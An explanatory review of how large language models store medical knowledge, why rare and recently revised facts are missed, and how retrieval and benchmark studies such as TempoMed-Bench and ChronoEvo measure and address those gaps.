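# Gaps in the medical knowledge of large language models, and retrieval as a remedy

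## How language models hold medical knowledge and how documents are supplied to them

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until its predictions fit a very large collection of text. That collection includes medical textbooks, journal articles, guidelines and patient forums, so the finished model can answer many medical questions without being given any documents. Its *parametric knowledge* is whatever it can state from its weights alone.

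Developers have two common ways to address gaps in a model's parametric knowledge. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. Knowledge injection changes the model's weights through further training or direct editing.

### How facts get into the weights

Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model receives the opening of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts each weight slightly to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

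This procedure does not treat facts as a special category. A model completes "The capital of Hungary is" with "Budapest", the example in *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), because its weights encode that association. It completes "Type 1 diabetes is treated with" with "insulin" for the same reason. Research surveyed in *The Future of Facts* (2026) places such associations mostly in the MLP layers, the blocks of the network that process each token's representation separately. The associations are not stored as separate entries, as they would be in a table. The weights also contain no reliable record of the textbook or year behind a given dose, which makes an answer harder to check.

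A model's weights can hold only a limited amount of knowledge, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites estimates of about 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter. Which facts the model retains depends largely on how often the training text repeats them. A fact repeated ten thousand times shifts the weights in roughly the same direction each time, whereas a fact from three case reports shifts them only three times, and later shifts for unrelated text can wipe out the effect. There are exceptions. In the training runs of *LMEnt* (2025), models gained and lost facts throughout, and they lost some that had occurred more than 1,000 times in a stretch of training while gaining some that had occurred ten times or fewer.

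*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a test question and its answer. Accuracy rose with the count, and the paper presented both correlational and causal evidence for the link. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the same relation appears early in the training of OLMo, an open model, and strengthens over time.

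Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put a curve through it. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and a verification program checked whether the references were real and accurate. For 16 models of known size, the quality of the references followed

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

where *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic (a stand-in for how much training text deals with it), and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The fitted values were 1.48 for α and 0.46 for β. On those values, a model ten times larger makes up for a literature more than a thousand times thinner. Size still does not close the gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in the test, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with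 about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. The curve explains about 60% of the variation, and scholarly references are only one type of fact.

Yi, Lever and colleagues (2025) tested medical facts more directly, though on older and smaller models, in *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?* They took facts from SNOMED CT, a large database of clinical terms and the relations between them, and turned each into a short question such as "What is Diabetes treated by?" They then counted the papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, that mention both terms in the fact. BioMedLM, a model trained on PubMed text, was about 23% less accurate, in relative terms, on facts with fewer than ten such papers than on facts with at least a thousand. For Meta's general-purpose Llama 2, the drop was about 17%. Thinly documented facts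 are also the norm in medicine, since about four fifths of the test facts had fewer than ten such papers. Part of the drop may come from the question format, because many of these facts have several correct answers, and Yi and colleagues found that models are less accurate on such questions. *Fact or Guesswork?* (2025) likewise traces models' errors on medical statements largely to rare conditions.

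A model that answers a question wrongly may still have the fact stored in its weights. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and access separately, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. To test storage, they gave a model the original article up to the point where the fact appears and let it continue. To test access, they asked about the same fact in several phrasings and in both directions. Frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time (here GPT-5 and Gemini 3), had stored 95–98% of the facts. However, they could not reliably produce 25–33% of them without intermediate reasoning. Rare facts were stored almost as well as popular ones but were much harder for the models to recall. When models reasoned first, they recalled 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not produce directly.

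This is encouraging for facts that Wikipedia covers. It is doubtful how far it applies to a drug interaction described in four case reports, because developers favour Wikipedia as training text and few subspecialty details get the same emphasis.

### The knowledge cutoff

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing, and developers usually publish it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives April 30, 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) page gives June 2026 for a model released on September 1, and defines the cutoff as the point up to which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". The delay between cutoff and release can be short, but the time since the cutoff grows every month that a hospital or a software company keeps the same model in service.

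A model's knowledge can also thin out well before its declared cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for the dates at which accuracy fell. Anthropic declared a cutoff of January 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4. On a scale from 0 to 2, the model's answers averaged 1.25 for events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that, so its knowledge had begun to thin out almost two years before the declared cutoff. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B lost most of its accuracy about ten months before its declared cutoff. It declined to answer only 32% of questions about events after that cutoff, compared with 95% for Claude Sonnet 4. A model that keeps answering past its cutoff is more dangerous in a clinic, because nothing in its answers shows that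 it lacks the relevant knowledge.

One cause is old text in the training data. *Dated Data* (2024) found that new crawls of the web contain a lot of it, and that developers' filters miss many near-copies of older versions of a page. Another cause is that people go on writing about an event for years, so only a handful of documents in the training data cover a guideline published a month before the cutoff, as with a rare fact.

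### Four kinds of gap

A model's medical knowledge can be out of date. Pęzik and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has a measured knowledge cutoff of about October 2023, whether a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL in factory workers calls for action. The European Union had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024, but the model applied older, less protective US thresholds without signaling any uncertainty. Revised clinical guidelines can cause the same problem. The US Preventive Services Task Force lowered the starting age for routine mammography from 50 to 40 in 2024, but years of articles giving the older age remained on the web and in the training data.

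Details from a narrow specialty may appear too rarely in training text for a model to recall them reliably. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, gave models the recorded findings of 2,000 real patients, such as seizures or short stature, and asked for a ranked list of diagnoses. Eight small open models, which a hospital could run on its own machines, ranked the right disease first in about 40% of cases when the disease affects at least one person in 100,000. For rarer diseases, the best of them did so in 4.6% of cases. Much larger models reached 15.8–22.4%, and a simple program that compares the patient's findings with curated disease profiles reached 25.6%. The program was decisively better than the small models but had no clear lead over the large ones. The evidence from this study that scarce training text explains the lower accuracy on rarer diseases is weaker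 than one would expect. When Jiang and colleagues compared diseases with similar amounts of literature, most of the accuracy gap remained, though they had too few matched pairs to settle the matter. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) cites another study in which open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even with the relevant findings in the prompt.

In other cases the model has the knowledge, but in the wrong form for the task. A model may describe chronic kidney disease caused by type 2 diabetes well and still fail to produce E11.22, its code in the US version of the International Classification of Diseases. The neighbouring codes E11.21 and E11.29 look just as plausible but mean something else. Text that explains the disease seldom contains the code. *The Future of Facts* also reviews work which found that training a model on "A is B" does not teach it "B is A",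 so a model trained on a table that leads from codes to descriptions may be unable to go from the description to the code.

Some medical information does not appear in any public text, such as a particular hospital's protocol for suspected sepsis or the potassium level its laboratory measured in a particular patient this morning. A larger model or a later training cutoff would not supply it. It has to come from the hospital's own systems when a user asks the question.

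### Retrieval, step by step

*Retrieval augmented generation for large language models in healthcare* (Amugongo, Mascheroni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks about the symptoms of KP.3, a new COVID-19 variant. A model whose training ended before the variant spread cannot answer. A search program can find recent articles on KP.3 and add them to the prompt, and the model can then use them to write its answer.

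The first step is to choose a corpus, the collection of documents to search. It can be as broad as PubMed or as narrow as one society's guidelines on liver disease, but the system can retrieve only what the corpus contains. Software next splits the documents into passages, often of a few hundred words, because whole documents are too long to compare with a question or to place in a prompt in large numbers. It then builds an index, a data structure that lets the system search quickly without rereading the corpus for every question.

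When a question arrives, a program called the retriever ranks the passages by how well they match it. There are two main ways to do this. Keyword search looks for the words of the question, and its standard formula is BM25:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t \in q} \ln\!\left(1+\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\right)\cdot\frac{f_{t,d}\,(k_1+1)}{f_{t,d}+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

The sum runs over the words *t* of the question *q*. The logarithm gives more weight to rare words. In it, *N* is the number of passages in the corpus and *n<sub>t</sub>* is the number that contain the word. The fraction increases with *f<sub>t,d</sub>*, the number of times the word appears in passage *d*, though each repeat adds less. It also corrects for the passage's length |*d*| relative to the average length *L*. The constant *k*<sub>1</sub> sets how quickly the gain from repeats shrinks, and *b* sets how strong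 the length correction is. BM25 works well for exact terms such as drug names and gene mutations, but it cannot match "heart attack" to "myocardial infarction".

Embeddings deal with that problem. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually hundreds or thousands of them, that represents a text, and a separate neural network produces it in such a way that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The retriever computes an embedding for the question and compares it with the stored embedding of each passage, usually by cosine similarity:

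$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{d})=\frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\|\mathbf{q}\|\,\|\mathbf{d}\|}=\frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. *Improving Large Language Model Applications in the Medical and Nursing Domains* (Miao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 67 medical RAG studies. Of these, 33 used embeddings alone, 6 used keywords alone, and 16 combined search methods.

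The retriever adds the *k* best passages to the prompt, where the designer sets *k*. The prompt usually numbers the passages and instructs the model to answer from them and cite them by number. The model's parametric knowledge can still affect its answer. *Memory vs. Context?* tested prompts that contradict a stored fact, for instance by moving the capital of Poland to London, and found that models fall back on the stored answer more often when the subject appears frequently in training text. This is a problem for medicine because the advice that a new guideline replaces is often the advice repeated most in training text.

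### A worked example

Suppose a doctor asks, "Can I start metformin at an eGFR of 38?" Metformin is a common diabetes drug, and eGFR is an estimate of kidney function from a blood test. The corpus holds three passages. To keep the arithmetic short, each embedding here has only three numbers, which stand for "metformin", "kidney function" and "starting treatment". The numbers in real embeddings don't have such clear meanings. The question's embedding is (2, 2, 1).

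| Passage | Embedding | Cosine similarity | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Measure kidney function at least once a year in patients on metformin." | (2, 2, 0) | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| B: "Avoid starting treatment at an eGFR between 30 and 45." | (0, 2, 2) | 0.71 | 1.45 |
| C: "Nausea and diarrhoea are common in the first weeks after starting metformin." | (2, 0, 1) | 0.75 | 0.94 |

For passage A, the numerator is 2·2 + 2·2 + 1·0 = 8 and the denominator is 3 × 2.83 = 8.49, which gives 0.94. Passage A is the closest match and is about metformin and kidneys, but it does not contain the answer. Passage B does, and its advice agrees with the US prescribing information, but it ranks last because the split into passages separated it from the heading that named the drug. With *k* set to 2, only A and C are added to the prompt. Both are accurate statements about metformin, but neither answers the question.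 The model then has to either say that the passages lack the answer or answer from its weights.

BM25 reverses the order and ranks Passage B first, because only B contains "eGFR". The scores in the table ignore small words, count "start" and "starting" as the same word and treat the passages as equally long. Neither method takes into account that 38 lies between 30 and 45, so the model has to work that out once it has the passage. Designers can fix this failure by copying the heading into every passage, by raising *k*, which also brings in more irrelevant text, or by merging the two rankings.

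Another fix is agentic search, in which the model decides what to search for, reads the results and may search again. After reading A and C, it could try "metformin eGFR threshold for starting". Conventional RAG searches only once, using the user's question, and puts all the top-ranked passages into the prompt. Only 6 of the 67 studies that Miao and colleagues reviewed, all from before June 2025, used agentic designs. Developers have since built search tools into their products, and OpenAI lists web search and file search among the tools of GPT-6 Astra.

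### Putting the knowledge into the weights instead

Knowledge injection takes three main forms. Continued pretraining resumes next-token training on new text, such as several years of recent journal articles. Fine-tuning trains the model on a smaller set of examples in the format the task requires, such as questions with correct answers or clinical notes with their codes. Knowledge editing changes selected weights to alter one fact, ideally without affecting anything else. Results are mixed, and edited models in particular tend to repeat a new fact more reliably in the wording of the edit than in a paraphrase.

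With retrieval, an update means replacing a document, and the next answer can use the new version. Injection needs a new round of training or editing for each update, and Pęzik and colleagues note the risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages older knowledge. Injection also requires access to the weights or a training service from the developer, and OpenAI offers no fine-tuning for GPT-6 Astra.

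Injection costs money up front but does not lengthen the prompt. Retrieval requires an index, and the retrieved passages lengthen the prompt for every question. Ten passages of 300 tokens each would add about three cents per question at GPT-6 Astra's standard price of $10 per million input tokens. That is little for a doctor with one question but a significant expense for a hospital that processes millions of notes.

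Answers based on retrieved documents are easier to check than answers from the model's weights, which come with no document, because a reader can compare them with the cited passage. Someone still has to make that comparison, since the model also generates the citation. Retrieval is the only practical choice for information that is inherently absent from the training data, such as patients' records. Retraining a model for every new laboratory result would be impractical, and a model trained on patients' records could reveal them in answers to other people.

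### Why a high examination score does not settle the matter

The best-known measure of medical knowledge in language models is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Its English test set has 1,273 questions with four options each, according to *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026). Scores have risen steeply. *From Small to Large* (2026) compares a best result of 60.2% in 2022 with 94.7% in 2026. On a public leaderboard, Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), the top nine models in April 2026 all scored about 96%, within half a percentage point of one another. The leader was o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, so the test no longer measures progress in newer models.

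These multiple-choice questions have always been a narrow test of the gaps described above. They do not change when guidelines do, and they cover what every new doctor should know, which is also what textbooks and websites repeat most often. The model chooses a letter and never has to produce a billing code or a dose unprompted, and Calderon and colleagues found that models often pick the right option for facts they cannot produce on their own. Each question includes all the patient information needed to answer it, so the questions do not test whether a model can find a missing laboratory result. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) adds that such questions usually capture a single moment, while clinical work proceeds in steps.

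Some of the score may not reflect medical knowledge. Anyone can download the MedQA questions and answers, so they may well be in the training data. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) cites research in which models sometimes chose the correct option even when key parts of the question were missing.

Scores on other tests have not risen at the same pace. On PubMedQA, which asks questions about biomedical research abstracts, *From Small to Large* reports a best score of 81.6% in 2026, against 81.2% for GPT-4 in 2023. It also found that Qwen 3.5 9B, which is small enough to run on a hospital's own computer, now beats GPT-4's 2023 score on MedQA. In the test by Jiang and colleagues, however, other small open models ranked the right diagnosis first for fewer than one in twenty patients with the rarest diseases.

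## Clinical guidelines that have been revised

Medical societies and health agencies revise their guidelines for diagnosing and treating a condition every few years, and some revisions overturn a routine step. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan et al., 2026) gives the example of invasive thyroid cancer that surgeons cannot remove. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centres, now puts immediate radiotherapy or drug treatment first, and its earlier routine of whole-body imaging with radioactive iodine is obsolete.

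MedQA's fixed answer key cannot show whether a model has kept up with revised guidelines, so researchers have built tests from questions whose answers have changed. Some of these tests make the model answer from its weights alone and check whether it gives the old answer or the new one. Others put the new guideline text in the prompt and measure how much of it appears in the answer.

### Questions whose answer has changed

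*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) takes its questions from Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews, each of which gathers the research on one medical question and draws a conclusion from it. Cochrane updates many of its reviews as new trials appear. In 2011, for example, its reviewers wanted larger trials before judging whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children. By 2019 they had concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk.

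GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, turned 16,501 Cochrane review abstracts published between 2000 and early 2024 into yes-or-no questions and gave each a verdict of "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and for 512 of them the verdict had changed, most often from "not enough information" to one of the other two. Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked and corrected the verdicts for all 512.

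Eight models then answered the 512 questions without any documents. Vladika and colleagues scored the answers twice, once as if the old verdicts were correct and once against the latest ones. They used the F1 score, which combines precision *P* (how often the model is right when it gives a certain verdict) with recall *R* (how many of the questions with that verdict it catches):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

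The figures below are averages over the three verdicts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | F1 against old verdicts | F1 against latest verdicts | Answers that match the old verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 | 39.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 | 40.6% |
| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 | 32.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 | 35.4% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 | 32.0% |
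| PMC-LLaMA 13B (medical) | 35.9 | 33.1 | 37.3% |
| BioMistral 7B (medical) | 36.3 | 35.3 | 37.1% |

The table doesn't fully support Vladika and colleagues' conclusion that all eight models rely on outdated knowledge. Six models scored higher against the old verdicts than the latest ones, but by less than five points, and Llama 3.3, which had the largest difference, scored higher against the latest. A program that picked verdicts at random would score about 33 in both columns and match the old verdict a third of the time, so most of these models barely beat guessing on either set. The old verdicts also include many more cases of "not enough information" (237, against 160 among the latest), so a cautious model that often gives this answer will look out of date even if its knowledge is current.

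Other results in the same study are more convincing. On the full set of 16,501 questions, the average score of five models was lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before it. Most of that decline came well before the models' knowledge cutoffs, so the cutoffs cannot explain it. Some models also named their sources. When asked whether probiotics prevent a dangerous bowel disease in very premature babies, Mistral 24B said yes and cited a 2014 Cochrane review. Cochrane's 2023 update found the evidence too uncertain and called for further large trials.

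Because OLMo 2's training data is public, Vladika and colleagues could search it for the title of every review in their set. The titles of older reviews tended to appear more often.

A simple form of retrieval, adding the abstract of the first PubMed result for each question to the prompt, raised the F1 scores of five models against the latest verdicts by 3 to 16 points. Qwen 2.5, the weakest without retrieval, gained the most and finished first, at 42.2. That is still a poor score, but the first search result may not be the latest review, or a review at all. The eight models date from 2023 to January 2025, and newer ones may do better.

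### Two editions of the same guideline

In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested models directly on guidelines and included stronger models. They collected guideline articles from PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text biomedical papers, and used a language model to link successive editions by the same organisation on the same topic, which produced 3,411 series. Where the full text of both editions was available, one model listed the recommendations that had changed, and another checked that the old and new versions concerned the same decision for the same patients.

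TempoMed-Bench is a set of multiple-choice questions built from the 721 changes that passed. Each question describes a patient or a clinical situation, names a guideline and its year, and asks what that guideline recommends. The five options are the current edition's recommendation, the outdated edition's recommendation, two plausible distractors that match neither, and "I don't know".

GPT-5 chose the current answer 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1%. GPT-4.1 was about as accurate, at 71.1%. GPT-4o scored lower, at 45.0%, largely because it chose "I don't know" for more than a third of the questions. Eleven open models scored between 46% and 60%.

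GPT-5 chose the outdated option about five times as often as both distractors together, so most of the wrong recommendations it chose had once been right. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, chose the outdated option less than twice as often as the distractors. The distractors may explain part of this difference, since a language model wrote them and a strong model may find them easy to rule out.

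Accuracy fell roughly linearly as guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at a model's knowledge cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest this is because recent recommendations appear less often in training text than long-established ones. The title counts from OLMo's training data fit this explanation.

The absence of a sharp drop is more surprising, because Claude Sonnet 4 did show one on unpredictable news events. Guidelines are easier to anticipate because a new edition often endorses trials published years earlier. A model may therefore have learned the evidence before the recommendation existed, and it can sometimes infer the new answer when given the options.

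Tests built from patient cases differ in how much scores fall on cases from after a model's cutoff. In the pilot study in *LiveClin* (2026), GPT-5 scored up to 45.0% on cases from before its cutoff and nearly 10 percentage points less on later ones. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 models did worse on cases published after their cutoff than on the full set, but the largest fall was only 3.99%. Both papers attribute the falls partly to contamination, meaning that the models had already seen some of the older cases in training. The falls therefore overstate the effect of outdated knowledge.

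### Recalling what a guideline used to say

Doctors and researchers sometimes need the old version of a guideline, for example to judge whether a treatment given in 2015 met the standards of its time or to interpret an old trial.

Guan and colleagues tested this by changing only the year in their questions. One question is about a Korean woman with a body mass index (BMI) of 24.2, a large waist, blood sugar in the diabetic range and a fatty liver. She is not obese under the Korean obesity society's 2022 guideline, because her BMI is below 25. She has clinical obesity under the 2024 guideline, which also takes into account waist size or body fat, as well as effects on health regardless of BMI. Across the models, accuracy on the historical versions was 25% to 54% of the accuracy on the current ones.

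The paper suggests that models may forget old knowledge during training. They could also ignore the year in the question and give whatever answer they consider best. In a further test on guidelines with exactly two editions, GPT-5 was asked whether it agreed with the old recommendation and whether it agreed with the new one, for every year from 2000 to 2026. A model that ignored the year would endorse the new recommendation throughout, and GPT-5 did so for 12.7% of the guidelines. It switched from the old recommendation to the new one at the right year for 3.6%. For 78.2%, its answers formed no consistent pattern. The test is strict, since a few stray answers among the 54 for each guideline can break a pattern, but the results suggest that GPT-5 has only a loose grasp of when a recommendation applied.

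### Letting the model search

Agentic search had mixed results when Guan and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 two sets of biomedical tools, ToolUniverse and Biomni, which can search PubMed and other sources. The effects ranged from a loss of 3.15 percentage points to a gain of 14.14.

| Model and tools | Current guidance | Historical guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
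| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 alone | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

GPT-5's starting score in the search comparison is nine points above its 70.7% in the main test, apparently because the comparison counts only definite answers. Excluding "I don't know" and invalid responses from the main results gives each model almost exactly its starting score in the comparison.

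Search helped more with historical guidance, where the models had more room to improve. Even the best combination, GPT-5 with ToolUniverse, got almost half of the historical questions wrong. For current guidance, the choice of tools mattered as much as having them, since ToolUniverse improved GPT-5's accuracy but Biomni reduced it.

The paper describes in detail one failure, on a question about follow-up after treatment for a rare stomach and bowel tumour. The model found the right Spanish guideline but still answered wrongly. Guan and colleagues blame conflicting documents from a general web search. Another possible cause is missing information, since the search log shows that PubMed returned the guideline's abstract, which contains no follow-up schedule.

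### When the new text is in the prompt

When an experimenter gives a model the relevant passage, the model doesn't have to search for it, so the result shows roughly the most that perfect retrieval could achieve. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, did this for 1,709 revised recommendations, a collection they call ChronoEvo.

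The 3,411 trajectories of Guan and colleagues were filtered to keep only pairs in which the later document clearly revised the earlier one. GPT-5 compared the full texts and extracted 1,849 changes, then rechecked each one in a separate step, which left 1,709. These fall into twelve types, of which additions are the most common (541). Others change a dose, a threshold, a diagnostic test, the group of eligible patients or the strength of the advice, and 73 replace one recommendation with another.

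ChronoEvo has three evidence conditions. In the closed-book condition, the model receives only the clinical topic. In the prior-only condition, it also receives the old recommendation and its year. In the full-evidence condition, it receives the old recommendation and the supporting evidence from the new guideline, and its task is to write the updated recommendation. The main results come from the full-evidence condition.

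A grader then judged each answer on three points. An answer *recognises* the revision if it reflects the direction or meaning of the change. It is *clinically correct* if it agrees with the current recommendation, and it *fully incorporates* the revision if it contains every clinically important part. Here are the results for eight of the 14 models:

| Model | Recognised | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
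|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.5% | 86.0% | 55.1% |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the test, identified almost every revision but left out or distorted something important in more than a fifth of its answers. About 8% were clinically wrong, even though the prompt contained the right evidence. Most of the remaining incomplete answers were clinically acceptable.

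Zeng and colleagues stress that recognition exceeded full incorporation in all 14 models, but this was almost guaranteed, because an answer that contains every part of a revision must also reflect its direction. The size of the gap is more informative. It was 20 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 26 to 37 points for the open models. Larger models in the same family were mostly more accurate, but no comparison within a family showed a statistically significant reduction in the gap. The medical models had no advantage either.

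Qwen3-4B, the small model that Zeng and colleagues studied most closely, had particular trouble with replacements. It recognised 94.5% of them but fully incorporated only 41.1%, whereas it fully incorporated 72.0% of the recommendations that the new guideline had simply removed. The figures for replacements are rough estimates because there were only 73. The differences across all twelve types were not statistically significant, but the difference between replacements and removals was.

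The length of the new recommendation was a clearer predictor. Other things being equal, an increase of one standard deviation in length roughly halved the odds of a complete answer. This suggests that much of the problem is ordinary omission, because a longer recommendation has more conditions to leave out.

The low rate of outdated advice supports this reading. 41.5% of Qwen3-4B's answers did not fully incorporate the revision, but only 5.9% of all its answers kept advice that the new guideline had dropped. Outdated advice was more common when the revision changed the strength of a recommendation (10.7%) or widened the group of eligible patients (10.6%) than when it added something new (3.0%).

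### One revision worked through

Guan and colleagues give the example of a change in rectal cancer treatment, which shows how an answer can mention a revision and still be unsafe. Many patients receive neoadjuvant therapy, which is treatment before surgery to shrink the tumour. In some of them the tumour seems to vanish, which doctors call a clinical complete response. These patients may be able to avoid surgery and be monitored closely instead, a strategy known as watch-and-wait.

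In 2021, three Spanish oncology groups wrote in a guideline that they could not formally recommend watch-and-wait, and reserved it for clinical trials and individually selected patients. The 2025 edition states that doctors should present it as an option to people with a well-documented clinical complete response, because its cancer outcomes are comparable to those of surgery.

In this example, a model receives the old recommendation and the new text and must write the updated advice. The three answers below are invented, and their ratings follow Zeng and colleagues' definitions.

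| Answer | Recognised | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
|---|---|---|---|
| "After neoadjuvant therapy for localised rectal cancer, present watch-and-wait as an alternative to surgery." | Yes | No | No |
| "After a well-documented clinical complete response, watch-and-wait may be considered in some patients." | Yes | Arguably | No |
| "After a well-documented clinical complete response, present watch-and-wait as an option, since cancer outcomes are comparable to those of surgery." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

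The opening answer gets the direction of the change right. Watch-and-wait used to be exceptional and is now an option that doctors should offer. But the answer omits the eligibility condition, so it covers every patient who has had neoadjuvant therapy, including those who still have a visible tumour and need an operation. A model could make this error by keeping the old recommendation's general wording, patients "after neoadjuvant therapy", and reversing only the verdict. Zeng and colleagues call such an error a critical qualifier omission, because the missing words change who should receive the treatment.

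The answer with "may be considered" keeps the condition but weakens the advice. It is unlikely to harm a patient, but it might lead a doctor not to mention an option that every eligible patient should hear about under the guideline. A reader who knew only that the guideline had changed would probably accept any of the three answers.

### Prompting and the clinicians' check

Zeng and colleagues explicitly told Qwen3-4B to prioritize the new evidence over conflicting or outdated advice, which might help if models relied too heavily on the old recommendation. Clinically correct answers rose from 80.2% to 82.6%, and answers with outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%. Full incorporation rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%, well within the margin of error. A natural next test would be to tell the model to go through the new recommendation and check for missing conditions, which this instruction did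 not do.

An orthopaedic surgeon and a cardiac surgeon also graded 300 answers without seeing the automatic grades. They judged that 92.3% of the answers recognised the revision, 79.3% were clinically correct and 52.0% fully incorporated the revision. Of the 144 answers that did not fully incorporate it, 61 were clinically wrong, compared with one of the 156 that did. An incomplete answer is therefore a serious warning sign, although more than half of the incomplete answers in this sample were still clinically correct.

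The sample deliberately overrepresented some types of revision, such as replacements, so its percentages do not apply to the whole collection. Two surgeons are also an odd choice to judge guidelines from every field of medicine. Even so, they confirmed the main finding and graded somewhat more strictly than the software did.

### Weighing the tests

TempoMed-Bench probably overstates how well models know current guidelines. It lists the current recommendation among the answer options, so a model only has to recognise it. It also names the guideline and the year, which a doctor with a quick question may not do. GPT-5's score of 70.7% is therefore better treated as an upper estimate of how often the model would state the current advice unaided.

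ChronoEvo requires written answers and so avoids this problem, but it relies on GPT-5 to extract the revisions, verify them and grade the answers. An error or bias in GPT-5 could therefore affect every stage, and the results may be skewed towards other OpenAI models. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol regrade all of Qwen3-4B's answers, and the gap between recognition and full incorporation was 31.4 points instead of 32.3. This is reassuring about the gap, though both graders are OpenAI models. On the 300 answers that physicians also graded, GPT-5 rated 57.3% as complete, while the physicians rated 52.0% as complete. If GPT-5 overrated the other answers by a similar amount, the true figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is a few points below 77.9%.

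Other features of ChronoEvo may have made the models look worse. The prompt asked for a direct and concise recommendation, but the grading required every clinically important component, so a model may omit a condition only because it was asked to be brief. The models also saw only selected evidence from the new guideline, whereas GPT-5 had checked the reference answer against the guideline text. If the selected evidence lacked a condition, no model could have included it. Recommendations written by physicians from the same prompts would be a useful comparison.

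The old recommendation in the prompt is a clue that something has changed, so the 98.0% recognition rate is surely higher than it would be for an ordinary question. But it also gives the model outdated wording to copy. A doctor's question would normally contain neither version, though a search may well return both editions of a guideline, leaving the model with much the same task. The model would then also have to identify the current edition, which ChronoEvo does not test.

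### Newly approved drugs

Published tests of models on drugs approved after their knowledge cutoff are hard to find, although such drugs should be the clearest case of missing knowledge. Cherla, Naci and colleagues (2025) come close in *Communication of uncertainties about recent cancer drugs in large language models*. They examined whether models accurately summarise what remains uncertain about the benefits and harms of ten cancer drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2019 and 2022. But by 2025 these drugs had been on the market for years, and they were the ones on which Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, spent the most, so they are likely to be among the better documented recent drugs.

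The nearest evidence comes from changes to the labels of existing drugs. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that had changed after February 16, 2026, the latest training cutoff that developers reported for the models tested. Sixty-two were new clauses in FDA drug labels, and the rest came mostly from finance, sport and the lives of well-known people. A program compared each revised label section, sentence by sentence, with its last version from before the cutoff. The researchers left out any clause that a model could work out from standard medical knowledge.

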